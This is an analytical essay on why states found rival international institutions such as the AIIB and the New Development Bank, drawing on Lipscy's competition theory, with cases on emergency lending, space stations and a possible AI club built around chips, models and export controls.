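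The AIIB's record since it opened is weaker evidence of why China founded it. Huikuri and Shim examined all 354 of its projects and found that it was more likely to lend to countries that borrowed heavily from the World Bank or sat on its board. They conclude that China is using the AIIB to win influence among states close to the United States. They found no support for the alternative explanation that these countries simply ask for more loans. A young bank may also prefer borrowers whose projects World Bank staff have already examined. Huikuri and Shim reject this explanation too, but it is difficult to rule out with data on approved loans alone.

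If China has political aims for the banks, it doesn't pursue them crudely. India is the AIIB's largest borrower, although it vocally opposes the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In late 2019 the economist Christopher Humphrey said in *Proliferating MDBs find politics a developing challenge* that he had looked for signs that China was using either bank to pay for Belt and Road projects and had found almost none. Both banks stopped new lending to Russia, a founding member of each, after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

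### Would an earlier reform have prevented the banks?

Wilson thinks China would probably not have formed the AIIB if it had persuaded the World Bank to give it a bigger say. Many people share this belief, but there is no record of an offer that would test it. If Congress had ratified the IMF reform on time in 2012, China would have had about 6 per cent of the votes, half its share of world output. The United States would have kept its veto, and the top posts would have gone to the same nationalities as before. By the third view's standard, this offer would have been inadequate.

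The World Bank's reform is a slightly better test of the blocked-reform view. In 2010 its members promised to make China the third-largest shareholder, but China still proposed the AIIB three years later, so this small concession evidently did not satisfy it. However, the members were slow to keep their promise, so a supporter of the view could say that China lost patience.

China continued building the AIIB after the IMF reform took effect. This proves little about its motives, because 57 governments had committed to the bank by then and abandoning it would have been humiliating.

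The case that slow reform of the existing institutions led to a new bank is stronger for the New Development Bank than for the AIIB. The New Development Bank's five founders have different political systems, and two of them, India and China, have a disputed border. Resentment of the existing institutions was one of the few things they shared, and prompt reform might have reduced it enough that they would not have bothered to found a bank together. China had the money and the diplomatic reasons to found the AIIB largely on its own. Earlier and larger reform might have delayed the AIIB or made it smaller, but probably would not have prevented it.

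### Who joined the AIIB

The United States publicly opposed the AIIB and pressured other governments not to join, as Qian, Vreeland and Zhao report in *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*. American officials said they doubted the bank would meet high standards of governance and environmental protection. In 2014 they reportedly urged South Korea and Australia to stay out, and neither signed the October memorandum.

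The American campaign to keep allies out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank collapsed in March 2015. China had set the end of that month as the deadline for becoming a founding member. On 12 March Britain became the first G7 country to announce that it would apply, and an American official complained to the *Financial Times* about its "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed within a week, and South Korea and Australia applied before the deadline. By mid-April China had announced 57 founding members, including four G7 countries.

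Britain joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank partly for commercial reasons. Prime Minister David Cameron called founding membership a matter of national interest, as The Conversation (2015) reported, and his government wanted London to become a centre for trading China's currency. Joining was also cheap, since Britain subscribed about $3 billion but had to pay in only about $600 million, over several years. It gave up nothing at the World Bank by joining.

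The 600 extra votes each founder received did little to attract members, since they were only about 0.05 per cent of the total. The chance to help write the rules mattered more. Broz and colleagues note that European members pressed the AIIB to adopt environmental, social and other policies much like the World Bank's. Some states that had once opposed IRENA had joined it for a similar reason.

Each decision to join also made the next one easier. Yu Wang followed governments' applications from 24 October 2014 to 31 March 2015 and found that countries were more likely to apply if they were less democratic or if their neighbours had already become members. The neighbour effect fits the rush in March well. A single holdout could hope that American opposition would keep the bank small, but once Britain and Germany had joined, the others would lose influence by staying out and would not hurt the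 bank much.

Japan and the United States could have joined the AIIB but declined. In this case, the established powers had to decide whether to accept a newcomer's rules. Japan had a particular reason to hesitate because it led the Asian Development Bank. Its government said it had doubts about the AIIB's governance and whether borrowers could repay. The Asia Foundation published an argument at the time that both countries were giving up any influence over the bank's rules. They may also have given up a chance to deny China a veto, since Japan's economy was so large that its entry could well have pushed China's share below the 25 per cent it needs to block major decisions.

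Canada, which had also stayed out in 2015, joined later. According to Huikuri and Shim, by January 2026 the AIIB had 110 members and had financed 354 projects in 38 economies, worth more than $61 billion in total. The World Bank's main lending arm now commits about that much in two years or less.

The AIIB has also excluded an applicant. In April 2015 China rejected Taiwan's application to be a founding member. Taiwan met the basic condition for joining because it belongs to the Asian Development Bank, but the AIIB's charter requires an applicant that is not a sovereign state to have a member apply on its behalf. Taiwan refused to let Beijing do that. It remains outside the AIIB and has not tried to found its own bank.

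### Do under-represented states follow China?

Broz and colleagues carried out the best-known statistical test of why other countries support China's economic leadership. They measured support by who attended the Belt and Road Forum, a summit in Beijing in May 2017 that was open to all countries. Twenty-nine heads of state or government attended, and another 56 countries sent cabinet ministers. The researchers chose not to use AIIB membership because the bank copies much of the World Bank's design and a government may join it to protect existing standards, which makes membership a poor sign of support for China.

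They then compared two sets of influences on leaders across up to 192countries. The first set could draw a leader towards China, and included trade agreements and places on the planned Belt and Road routes. The second could turn a leader against the existing order, and included financial crises, unrest during IMF programmes and having too few votes at the IMF.

All the pull factors mattered, and so did financial trouble. Countries whose leaders attended had been through an average of 6.5 financial crises since 1990, compared with about 4 for the rest. Neither under-representation at the IMF nor complaints about American trade restrictions made a detectable difference to attendance.

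This finding may be weaker evidence against theories that emphasise votes than it first appears, because of how Broz and colleagues measure under-representation. They subtract a country's share of world output from its share of IMF votes. This makes the United States, with about 24 per cent of output and 17 per cent of votes in 2015, one of the most under-represented countries in the world, and it sent only a low-level delegation. Some of their models control for the size of economies and produce the same result, which partly answers this objection.

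The other reason is that the test concerns followers. A small country with a few tenths of a per cent of the votes at the IMF would remain unimportant there even if its share doubled, so it has little reason to care about being under-represented. A country the size of China or India might care a great deal. Under-representation could therefore help explain who founds a rival institution but not who joins it, in which case Pratt's results and those of Broz and colleagues are compatible.

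### The New Development Bank's slow growth

The New Development Bank admitted no new members in its first six years. Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2021, Egypt in 2023 and Algeria in 2025, bringing the total to nine members. The governors also approved Colombia and Uzbekistan in 2025. They had approved Uruguay in 2021, but it had still not completed the membership process by 2025.

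In 2019 the New Development Bank's finance director, Leslie Maasdorp, told Wilson that he expected membership to at least double by the mid-2020s and to include developed countries. Membership nearly doubled, but no Western country has joined.

The entry terms probably largely explain why the New Development Bank has fewer members than the AIIB. A rich country that joined could not borrow, hold more than 7 per cent of the votes or compete for the presidency. The founders also had to agree on each new member, and a country that pleased one founder might worry another. China needed a large membership for the AIIB because it wanted international approval and cheap credit. The BRICS governments cared more about keeping control, and they could start lending with the capital they had.

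By mid-2025 the New Development Bank had approved about $40 billion for some 120 projects. That is a large sum for nine members, but Brazil, India and China can each borrow far more elsewhere.

### How to find out whether votes mattered

Chinese government papers from 2009 to 2013 would be the most useful evidence. If officials made the AIIB conditional on the outcome of the IMF and World Bank reforms, or discussed how many votes would make the bank unnecessary, that would strongly support the blocked-reform view. If they planned on the assumption that Congress would ratify the reform, under-representation can't have been essential. Indian and Brazilian papers could test the same view for the New Development Bank, and might show whether those governments worried more about American dominance or about being left out of a bank that China would build alone.

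Without the archives, the best way to test whether under-representation led states to found the banks is to compare countries that were equally under-represented but differed in wealth and ambition. If those with large reserves and regional ambitions founded banks and the others did not, under-representation would look like a minor cause. The World Bank's members could create a better test than any available now by offering China votes close to its share of world output and an open contest for the presidency.

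## When outsiders can reproduce what an institution offers

All three views depend on what a dissatisfied state could get elsewhere, and each would be more useful if analysts could judge this in advance. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy suggests doing so by asking how easily others could do the institution's work.

### Lipscy's theory of competition

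Lipscy borrows from the economics of industry, where competition forces firms to keep prices low and quality high. In international institutions, competition instead changes how members bargain with one another. A member that can get much the same benefit from another institution, a single government or a private lender can credibly threaten to leave. The other members must then give it more say or let the institution lose importance. If the member has no such alternative, its threat isn't credible, and the institution can keep an outdated distribution of votes for decades.

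Two features of a policy area largely determine how much competition there is. One is network effects, which make something more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Can the Liberal Order be Sustained?* gives languages as an example and applies the idea to bodies such as the UN and the IMF, whose members lose out if they leave a network that everyone else still uses. The other is barriers to entry, meaning the money, expertise, information and time that a newcomer needs before it can offer anything comparable.

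Internet domain names have very strong network effects. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, wrote that many people wanted the United States to share its authority over the system. But a second system would have been little use, since the same address could have led to different sites. The United States kept its formal authority until 2016. Agricultural aid is at the other extreme because a donor can easily give it through another body. When the United States threatened to withdraw its money from the International Fund for Agricultural Development, it got voting rules that suited it better.

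Lipscy wrote mainly about members that want more influence, but the same two features help determine whether a barred state could build a substitute.

### The World Bank and the IMF

Lipscy's best evidence comes from comparing the World Bank with the IMF. His earlier article, *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), treats their membership and internal rules as identical, but their work differs. The World Bank finances projects such as roads and schools, which almost anyone with money can do, and many governments, banks and charities do. The IMF rescues countries from financial crises, which requires large sums at short notice, close knowledge of many economies, and the ability to impose unpopular conditions. Lipscy therefore expected the World Bank to adjust to changes in economic power faster than the IMF.

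Japan's campaign for more influence fits this well. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked fifth in IMF votes. In the early 1980s it demanded more votes and more Japanese staff at the IMF and World Bank, along with recognition for its ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984. At the IMF it reached second place, shared with Germany, only under a 1990 agreement that took effect in 1992. Lipscy also finds that for more than half a century Germany, Italy and Japan, which lost the Second World War, had fewer IMF votes relative to their economies than the G7 countries that won it.

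The two institutions have the same members and rules, so those can't explain why Japan did better in one of them. But competition isn't the only difference between the institutions. Every few years, the World Bank has to ask donors for new contributions to its fund for the poorest countries, which gave Japan regular chances to withhold money.

China's experience fits the theory less well. After the reforms agreed in 2010 took effect, China had a larger share of the votes at the IMF than at the World Bank, the opposite of what the theory predicts. China's founding of the AIIB is consistent with the theory, which expects dissatisfied states to leave or build rivals where alternatives are easy to create. But if both reform and departure confirm the theory, only an institution that has many competitors, refuses to change and stays important anyway would contradict it, and the World Bank in the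 early 2010s came fairly close to that description.

Wang and Sampson help explain the discrepancy. They find that China had more success with its complaints about policy than with those about votes. If China gains a percentage point of the votes, other members lose one, whereas the World Bank can lend more for infrastructure without taking influence from anyone. A credible outside option may therefore get a state better policies long before it gets the state more power. They also find that outside pressure worked best after China had pressed for change from within.

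### Emergency lending in Asia

The Chiang Mai Initiative shows how hard it is to replace the IMF, even for governments with plenty of money. In July 1997 a financial crisis began in Thailand and spread through the region. Many Asians resented the spending cuts and economic reforms that the IMF demanded in return for its loans. Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund that September, but the United States and the IMF opposed it, China did not support it, and Japan dropped the plan.

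In May 2000 China, Japan, South Korea and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed on a more modest network of bilateral promises to lend each other foreign currency. They replaced it in 2010 with a single agreement worth $120 billion, which they doubled to $240 billion in 2014. Japan and China (including Hong Kong) each promised 32 per cent of the money, South Korea 16 per cent and the ASEAN countries 20 per cent. Each government keeps its share in its own reserves until another member asks to borrow.

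The Chiang Mai Initiative, East Asia's currency swap agreement, still relies on the IMF. At first a member without an IMF programme could borrow only 10 per cent of its limit. The members raised this to 20 per cent in 2005, 30 per cent in 2014 and 40 per cent in 2021. South Korea's limit is $38.4 billion, so it could borrow about $15.4 billion without an IMF programme, far less than its 1997 rescue package of roughly $58 billion.

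By 2025 no member had ever borrowed under the initiative. When South Korea ran short of dollars in October 2008, it obtained a $30 billion credit line from the US Federal Reserve instead. Myanmar, which has far smaller reserves, borrowed from the IMF during the pandemic.

China alone holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, but a competitor to the IMF would need more than money. In an interview with the Stanford News Service, *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy said that it would also need access to sensitive information and the political cover that a broad membership provides. China and Japan, the most likely lenders, did not want to lend without conditions, but neither wanted to order a neighbour to cut its budget. The IMF could set the conditions and take the blame. It can also spread its risks more widely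 than a regional lender, because neighbouring countries often get into trouble at the same time, as they did in 1997.

The Federal Reserve's loan to South Korea shows that the IMF has some competition. China has become another alternative. Sebastian Horn and colleagues counted about $240 billion in Chinese rescue lending to 22 countries between 2000 and 2021. In Lipscy's theory, a single government can be a competitor, so the IMF's monopoly on emergency lending may have weakened since Japan's campaign. But these lenders choose whom to help, and a country that neither the United States nor China wants to rescue still has few alternatives to the IMF.

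### Space stations and the Moon

Human spaceflight has even higher barriers to entry than emergency lending but much weaker network effects. A state needs rockets, spacecraft, trained crews and decades of spending to run its own space station, but the station works well without any other country taking part.

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the main agreement on the International Space Station in 1998, and crews have lived there continuously since November 2000. China, which had sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, said in 2007 that it wanted to take part, but the United States was unwilling to include it. China launched the core of its own permanent station in April 2021 and completed the three-part structure in late 2022.

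China now has enough space capability to share it with other countries. It has agreed to train Pakistani astronauts for a visit to its space station, and it leads the lunar base project that it and Russia announced in 2021. By 2025 about a dozen countries had joined the project, including Pakistan, Egypt, South Africa and Venezuela. The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies, in October 2020. About 60 countries had signed them by early 2026.

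The difference in membership is a weaker measure of the two sides' strength than it seems, because a government can sign the Accords, which are not legally binding, without contributing any equipment to the American lunar programme. Thailand and Senegal have joined both the Chinese project and the Accords. As with the development banks, dual membership let smaller states avoid choosing between sponsors.

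China built its own space station, but this did not get it into the International Space Station. The partners in that project had never relied on China, so they lost nothing when it built a separate station, and the United States wanted to keep American technology from China. When members exclude a state for security reasons, its ability to build a substitute may not make them more willing to admit it, and may even make them more suspicious.

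### Chips and computing capacity

An AI club could offer its members several benefits, and Lipscy's two features vary widely among them. A benefit would give the club little influence over outsiders if they could easily reproduce it or if members couldn't keep it to themselves.

| Benefit | Worth more when more states take part? | How hard to reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Somewhat, as more buyers support more research and software | Extremely hard |
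| Computing capacity | Only a little | Mostly a matter of money and electricity, once chips are available |
| Frontier models | Only a little | Very hard |
| Open-weight models | Somewhat, as developers share tools | Hard to train, but easy to copy |
| Safety-test results | Yes, if many governments accept the same tests | Fairly easy for open models, hard for closed ones |
| Access to markets | Yes, strongly | Impossible for most states, partly possible for China |

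Advanced chips are the strongest source of leverage. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. These machines contain parts from a large network of specialised suppliers, and chipmakers need years of experience to use them well. A 2026 commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, points out that the fast memory AI chips need is another bottleneck.

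The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and coordinated its controls with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide system that sorted countries into three tiers. The Atlantic Council, in *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), reports that the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to their place in the second tier, which would have kept them at least a generation behind the best technology. The Trump administration withdrew the system before it was clear whether such states would seek other suppliers. All three countries have since joined Pax Silica, whose members get help buying American AI products.

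Washington does not always use this leverage fully. In December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip, but not its newest chips, to approved customers in China. Chinese officials reportedly discouraged purchases because they wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. China also has leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment requires. The Atlantic Council notes that the members of Pax Silica still depend on minerals from outside the group.

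Countries with money and electricity can turn chips into computing capacity fairly quickly. The Gulf states have both, so they could build large data centres if someone sold them the chips. Poorer countries would usually have to rent capacity. Most of the world's capacity is now American. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

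A country that rents chips from abroad doesn't have to build anything, but the owner can cut off its access. Owning chips is safer, at least until they wear out or become outdated.

### Frontier models and open weights

The strongest publicly available AI models in late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They keep the weights (the trained parameters) on computers they control and provide access over the internet, which they can withdraw. According to Caixin Global, one leading American developer briefly did so in 2026. Network effects matter little because a model does not become much better at writing software when more countries use it. A club's leverage would come from the difficulty of training a comparable model, which takes huge numbers of chips and scarce expertise.

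Open-weight models are different because a company can't take back weights it has released. The best of these models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, are Chinese and are behind the American frontier. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months on standard tests.

American companies use the Chinese models too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees described how start-ups and large companies had adopted them, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for much of the work. If companies with full access to American models choose them, outsiders will not join a club just to get a capable chatbot.

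For some purposes, a delay of several months matters a great deal. Suppose the best models double in some ability every six months. A model six months behind then has half the leader's ability. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same delay leaves it with a quarter. A company using a model to answer customers' questions might not notice, but a government that wants to find weaknesses in its own computer systems before an attacker does might consider access to the newest models essential.

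### Test results and markets

Safety-test results are a weaker reason to join. Any competent institute can download an open-weight model and test it. To test a closed model thoroughly, it needs the developer's cooperation, which the British and American governments can get more easily than most. A club could therefore offer information that outsiders can't produce themselves. But members might well share the most important results anyway, because they too are safer when other countries act on a warning that a model helps people make weapons.

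Tests do have network effects. A certificate is worth more if many governments accept it, since a company can then test its model once and sell it widely. Tran argues that AI systems are so hard to inspect directly that authority passes to whoever runs trusted auditing and certification, and expects middle powers such as Singapore, South Korea and India to gain influence by doing this for both the United States and China. That seems plausible for commercial testing but less so for military systems, which neither the United States nor China is likely to open to a third country's inspectors.

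Access to markets could be a much stronger incentive. If the club's members accepted each other's certificates and barred uncertified products, an outside company would lose customers that its own government couldn't replace. This resembles Gruber's mechanism, in which a few states make staying out worse for the rest. The United States and the European Union together would have enormous leverage of this kind. But China's domestic market is large enough to support its own companies, and China could offer others access to it.

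The American offer in early 2026 was less generous than this reasoning might suggest. The Atlantic Council found that foreign companies appeared ineligible for the American government's programme for exporting complete packages of AI technology. A partner country could buy the products more easily, but its firms would not share in the sales.

### Whether hardware can be divided and models cannot

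The commentary in Caixin Global argues that rival blocs could divide AI hardware but not AI models. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. To ban the use of a model, they would have to police every developer and business. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. On this argument, the chip industry will probably split in two while software continues to cross borders.

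The argument is broadly right about models that companies have already released, but hardware is harder to divide than it suggests. The central estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The division between markets would therefore be fairly leaky. Export controls still have some use, because smuggling is slow and unreliable for a company that needs a hundred thousand matching chips in one place.

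A free model still needs chips to run on, and a country needs a lot of them to offer the model to millions of people or have it work for hours on difficult tasks. Whoever controls the supply of chips therefore has some control over how much use outsiders get from open weights, though not over whether they have them.

Distillation makes the position of open models less secure. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the best alternative to American models depends partly on access to them, and American companies could weaken that alternative by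 restricting who uses their models. According to the commentary, distillation leaves almost no trace, which would make such restrictions difficult to enforce. But the agencies evidently believed they had enough evidence to name companies, so very large campaigns may be easier to detect.

Several developments could overturn the argument. China might, for example, learn to make advanced lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Success would deprive a Western club of its best means of pressure on China. It would probably also deepen the division between Chinese and foreign hardware, as Caixin Global suggests, because China would have less reason to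 buy foreign equipment.

Chinese companies release their best weights partly to win users, and they might stop once they have enough customers or if their government decides the models are too useful to give away. Alibaba already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025. If releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind newer models every month.

Governments could also divide the market for models without controlling every download. The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and government suppliers would probably obey such rules, even if many individuals did not. Most of the money in AI could then stay within each bloc while the weights remained available everywhere.

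### What would draw outsiders into an AI club

Outsiders' strongest reasons to join would be reliable access to chips, frontier models and the members' markets. Most could get ordinary AI models without joining, and do their own testing. They could also build or rent computing capacity if someone were willing to supply them.

For wealthy middle powers such as Singapore and the Gulf states, the natural choice is to join the club for its hardware and keep using Chinese models where these are cheaper. Tran describes a similar pattern of "selective alignment", and says that states also deliberately delay to see which technology will prevail. The club could stop this only by making members give up Chinese technology, which some states would find too demanding. Members with too little say in the club would gain only modest leverage by threatening to leave, because open models would replace some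 of what they lost but not the chips.

Poorer countries have less bargaining power and less to lose. A free model is of little use to a country without reliable electricity and computing capacity, so whichever side paid for these would have a good chance of attracting that country. Poorer countries could also accept help from both sides, as Senegal has done in space policy.

China differs from all of these because it can train its own models and has a large market. The main thing a club could offer it is advanced chips and the machines that make them, which an American-led club would be least willing to share. China is already spending heavily to develop its own, and it would probably continue even if the club offered to admit it, since the members could later change their minds. If China began producing working chips with domestic lithography machines, other outsiders would still depend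 on the club at first, because Chinese factories would need to supply Chinese companies before they had many chips to export.

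## What rival institutions do to existing ones

Once a rival institution opens, the existing one has to work alongside it. Political scientists disagree about how much harm this does. Pessimists think rivals break up a common set of rules and weaken the institution that upheld them. Optimists think rivals give dissatisfied states leverage, which gets them better terms and makes cooperation more stable in the long run.

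The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that rival institutions do four kinds of damage. A second set of rules makes it less clear what states expect of one another and makes violations harder to detect. Governments also feel less bound by law when they can choose which law to follow. Finally, keeping up with several institutions is hardest for poor states, which have few lawyers and diplomats to spare. Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argue instead that overlapping institutions tend to settle into a division of labour, because their members still want the benefits of cooperation.

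### Founding a rival as a signal

In *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, Faude and Parizek (2020) combine the two positions. They think a rival institution does damage at first and may do good later.

Their argument begins with an institution that benefits all its members, but some much more than others. The members who get less ask for a change. As in the earlier bargaining example, because challengers sacrifice little by complaining, the defenders underestimate their resolve and refuse a reform that both sides would have preferred to a break. Challengers sacrifice more by gradually ceasing to obey the rules, but this can look half-hearted.

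Founding a rival institution is more convincing because it is expensive, it may attract few members, and the challengers lose some of the benefits of common rules. The defenders learn that the challengers are serious but still want multilateral rules of some kind, since a state that had given up on them could have acted alone.

Faude and Parizek use a geometric model to show what happens next. Each side wants the other to adjust its behaviour a lot and to adjust little itself. In these illustrative numbers, which are not theirs, the challenger wants to adjust by 2 while the defender adjusts by 10, and the defender wants the reverse. A side's loss is the straight-line distance between the outcome it gets and the outcome it wants. Under the original rules, the challenger adjusts by 7 and the defender by 5. Both figures are 5 away from what the challenger wants, so its loss is √(5² + 5²), or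 about 7.1.

| Situation | Challenger adjusts by | Defender adjusts by | Challenger's loss | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 7 | 5 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Two conflicting sets of rules | 2 | 2 | 8.0, plus founding costs | 8.0 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

When a rival institution opens, each side acts only on its own preferences, and both are worse off than before. Neither side wants this to last, but each wants a settlement close to its own rules. Faude and Parizek expect the two sides to reach one through a series of small concessions. The institutions may then govern the field jointly or divide it so that they no longer overlap.

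In this example the two losses add up to 11.3 both before the quarrel and after the compromise. The compromise moved benefits from the defender to the challenger, and the quarrel harmed both in the meantime. Faude and Parizek would reply that the original arrangement probably wouldn't have lasted, because members who think an institution is unfair gradually stop complying with it, so a short quarrel may well be better than a slow decline. They support this with a computer simulation of many rounds of bargaining, in which the outcome depends partly on how soon the compromise comes.

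The argument applies only under demanding conditions, as its proponents admit. The benefits must be uneven, and the two groups must be fairly united and about equally powerful. The deadlock must come from the challengers' inability to show their resolve. Both groups must also be willing to trade concessions afterwards, which comes close to assuming the good outcome that the argument predicts. The condition about resolve also excludes quite a few cases. For example, the Obama administration already supported the IMF reform that China wanted, so it didn't need a signal of China's resolve, although the new bank may have helped to persuade Congress.

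### Development loans and modified crops

Faude and Parizek test the argument on two cases, the first of which is the AIIB. Many observers expected it to do serious damage by setting off a race to the bottom, in which borrowers would go to whichever bank had the weakest protections for the environment and local people.

This didn't happen on any large scale. Countries with close ties to the United States insisted on familiar standards before they joined, so the accommodation began before the AIIB opened. The AIIB and the World Bank then agreed to finance projects jointly, with the World Bank as lead supervisor. For a hydropower project in Pakistan, the AIIB relied on the World Bank to judge whether the borrower was complying with the rules. By July 2019, the AIIB had co-financed 55 per cent of its approved projects with other development banks.

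The AIIB case shows that a large new bank need not wreck cooperation. It is much weaker evidence that founding a bank wins concessions, because the AIIB did most of the adjusting, as Faude and Parizek acknowledge. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to a capital increase that raised China's share of the votes to about 5.7 per cent. The AIIB may have contributed to that decision, but the members had already promised regular reviews of their shareholdings.

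The AIIB is also an ambiguous signal of China's resolve. Faude and Parizek concede that a bank so compatible with the World Bank shows less resolve than a hostile one would have. China also expected the bank to bring it contracts, influence and prestige. Founding it reveals resolve only if a less determined state wouldn't have found it worthwhile, and those benefits might have persuaded such a state anyway.

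Their second case, trade in genetically modified crops, is about rules. The United States treats modified and conventional crops alike if they are substantially equivalent, while the European Union allows restrictions as a precaution when the science is uncertain. WTO rules favoured the American approach, because a country could restrict imports only on the basis of a scientific risk assessment or recognised international standards. Importing countries could not change this within the WTO, so they negotiated the Cartagena Protocol under the UN biodiversity convention. It lets a country refuse modified organisms even when the evidence of harm is incomplete. (Faude and Parizek credit the EU with leading this coalition, but developing countries pushed at least as hard.)

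The conflict hurt both sides. It split the market for modified crops, so exporters lost economies of scale, and nobody could be sure which rules would prevail. Faude and Parizek describe how each side accommodated the other. The protocol's strictest procedure requires an importing country's consent in advance, but negotiators limited it so that it did not cover much of the trade. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled on a complaint against the EU by the United States, Canada and Argentina. Faude and Parizek read the ruling as letting each country decide how strictly to regulate its own market.

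The WTO panel found that the EU had delayed approvals of genetically modified crops without justification and that several member states had banned them without a proper risk assessment. It declined to take the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety into account because the complaining countries were not parties to it. The EU continued to restrict modified crops afterwards, so the two sides seem to have accepted the conflict without resolving it.

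### Why some rivals lead to conflict

Faude and Fuss expect open conflict only when a rival's founders disliked the incumbent's rules. They reason that the incumbent's supporters have just defeated an attempt to change those rules, so they will defend them against a new body that promotes different ones. Founders who only wanted more votes don't object to the existing rules and can copy them. Founders who thought something was missing, as with the Global Environment Facility, will design the new body to complement existing ones.

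Their example of conflict is IRENA. They note that the IEA spent only 2 per cent of its budget on renewables in 2009, and cite government statements as evidence that the conflict continued after IRENA was founded. In 2015, for example, Australia's energy minister used an IEA forecast to defend coal. But this shows disagreement about coal, which would have existed without either agency. Neither agency can order a country to close a coal mine or build a wind farm, and the two now publish joint reports.

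Faude and Fuss treat the AIIB as a dispute about votes, but China had objected to the World Bank's loan conditions and its retreat from infrastructure before it campaigned for more votes. On their theory, those complaints should have caused some conflict over rules. The European members may have prevented it by insisting on standards like the World Bank's. If so, a rival institution's effect depends less on its founders' motives, and more on who else joins, than Faude and Fuss suggest.

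The modified crops case also complicates Faude and Fuss's prediction. It was plainly a dispute over rules, and if Faude and Parizek are right, it ended in accommodation. Faude and Fuss sensibly allow that conflict may lead to coordination in the long run, but they set no time limit, which makes their prediction hard to refute.

### What the AIIB did to the World Bank

The best evidence that the AIIB took business from the World Bank comes from a comparison of 155 countries that borrowed from the World Bank between 1992 and 2019, including 31 developing countries that helped to found the AIIB. Because the founders' borrowing had followed a different trend from other countries' before 2016, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many new World Bank infrastructure projects the founders would have had without founding the AIIB. On average, each founder had about 0.66 fewer projects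 per year than estimated, a reduction of about 22 per cent.

The fall was largest in 2017. By 2019 it was smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero. The analysis ends there because the pandemic distorted lending in 2020. The World Bank also seems to have committed less money to the founders' infrastructure, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Other projects, such as those in health and education, did not decline, which makes sense because the AIIB lent only for infrastructure at first.

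Founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB also had fewer World Bank projects, so AIIB loans did not simply replace World Bank loans. The researchers suggest that the new bank emboldened these governments to avoid the World Bank's slow procedures and intrusive advice. This is possible, but a government takes a risk if it passes up one lender before it has a loan from another, and the direct evidence of motive comes from very few interviews.

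The United States might also have punished the founders by opposing their projects. Qian and colleagues found that the American director at the World Bank was more likely to oppose or abstain on new projects only for founders closer to the United States. Washington apparently minded defection more when it came from friends, from whom it expected more. However, the founders did not face tougher World Bank loan conditions, and weak evidence suggests that their conditions became lighter.

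Competition may also improve an existing institution's work. Reinsberg and Faude used evaluators' ratings of World Bank projects in 109 countries from 1994 to 2013. Projects that the Bank approved when a new competitor had entered the field scored up to 0.18 points higher on a six-point scale. Their study, *How does inter-institutional competition affect the performance of multilateral development finance institutions?*, appeared in *Cooperation and Conflict* in May 2026, and they describe it in *Do multilateral lenders perform better under competition?*

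Projects already under way did not improve. This supports Reinsberg and Faude's explanation that staff facing competition design better projects but can do little about contracts they have already signed. If the Bank had simply become better managed, older projects should have improved too. But the gain is small, at less than 4 per cent of the distance between the worst and best scores, and the data end before the AIIB opened. Other development banks showed no similar improvement, and some did worse. Reinsberg and Faude suspect that smaller banks spread their staff too thinly when they try to defend their market share.

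### Why the banks resemble one another

Rival banks do not seem to have fragmented the rules of development lending. Heldt and Schmidtke (2019), in *Explaining coherence in international regime complexes*, studied 27 development banks founded since the World Bank and found them very similar. Nearly all have a board of governors, a board of directors and a fairly independent staff, and all have formal rules for choosing and approving projects.

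They attribute this largely to the World Bank's head start. Governments had already adapted to its way of working and wanted compatible designs. The World Bank also helped design more than a third of the new banks, and 21 of the 27 have dealt with it regularly since their creation. Even without direct help, new banks learned from its published research and hired people who had worked there. Five of the AIIB's eight senior managers had come from older development banks, as had three of the New Development Bank's five. A Brazilian official who helped design the AIIB called it "essentially a copy of the World Bank".

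Heldt and Schmidtke's standard for coherence is rather easy to meet, though, because banks with weak loan conditions and banks with strict ones both count as having formal lending rules. They warn that a few regional banks with weak conditions, or none, could set off a race to the bottom.

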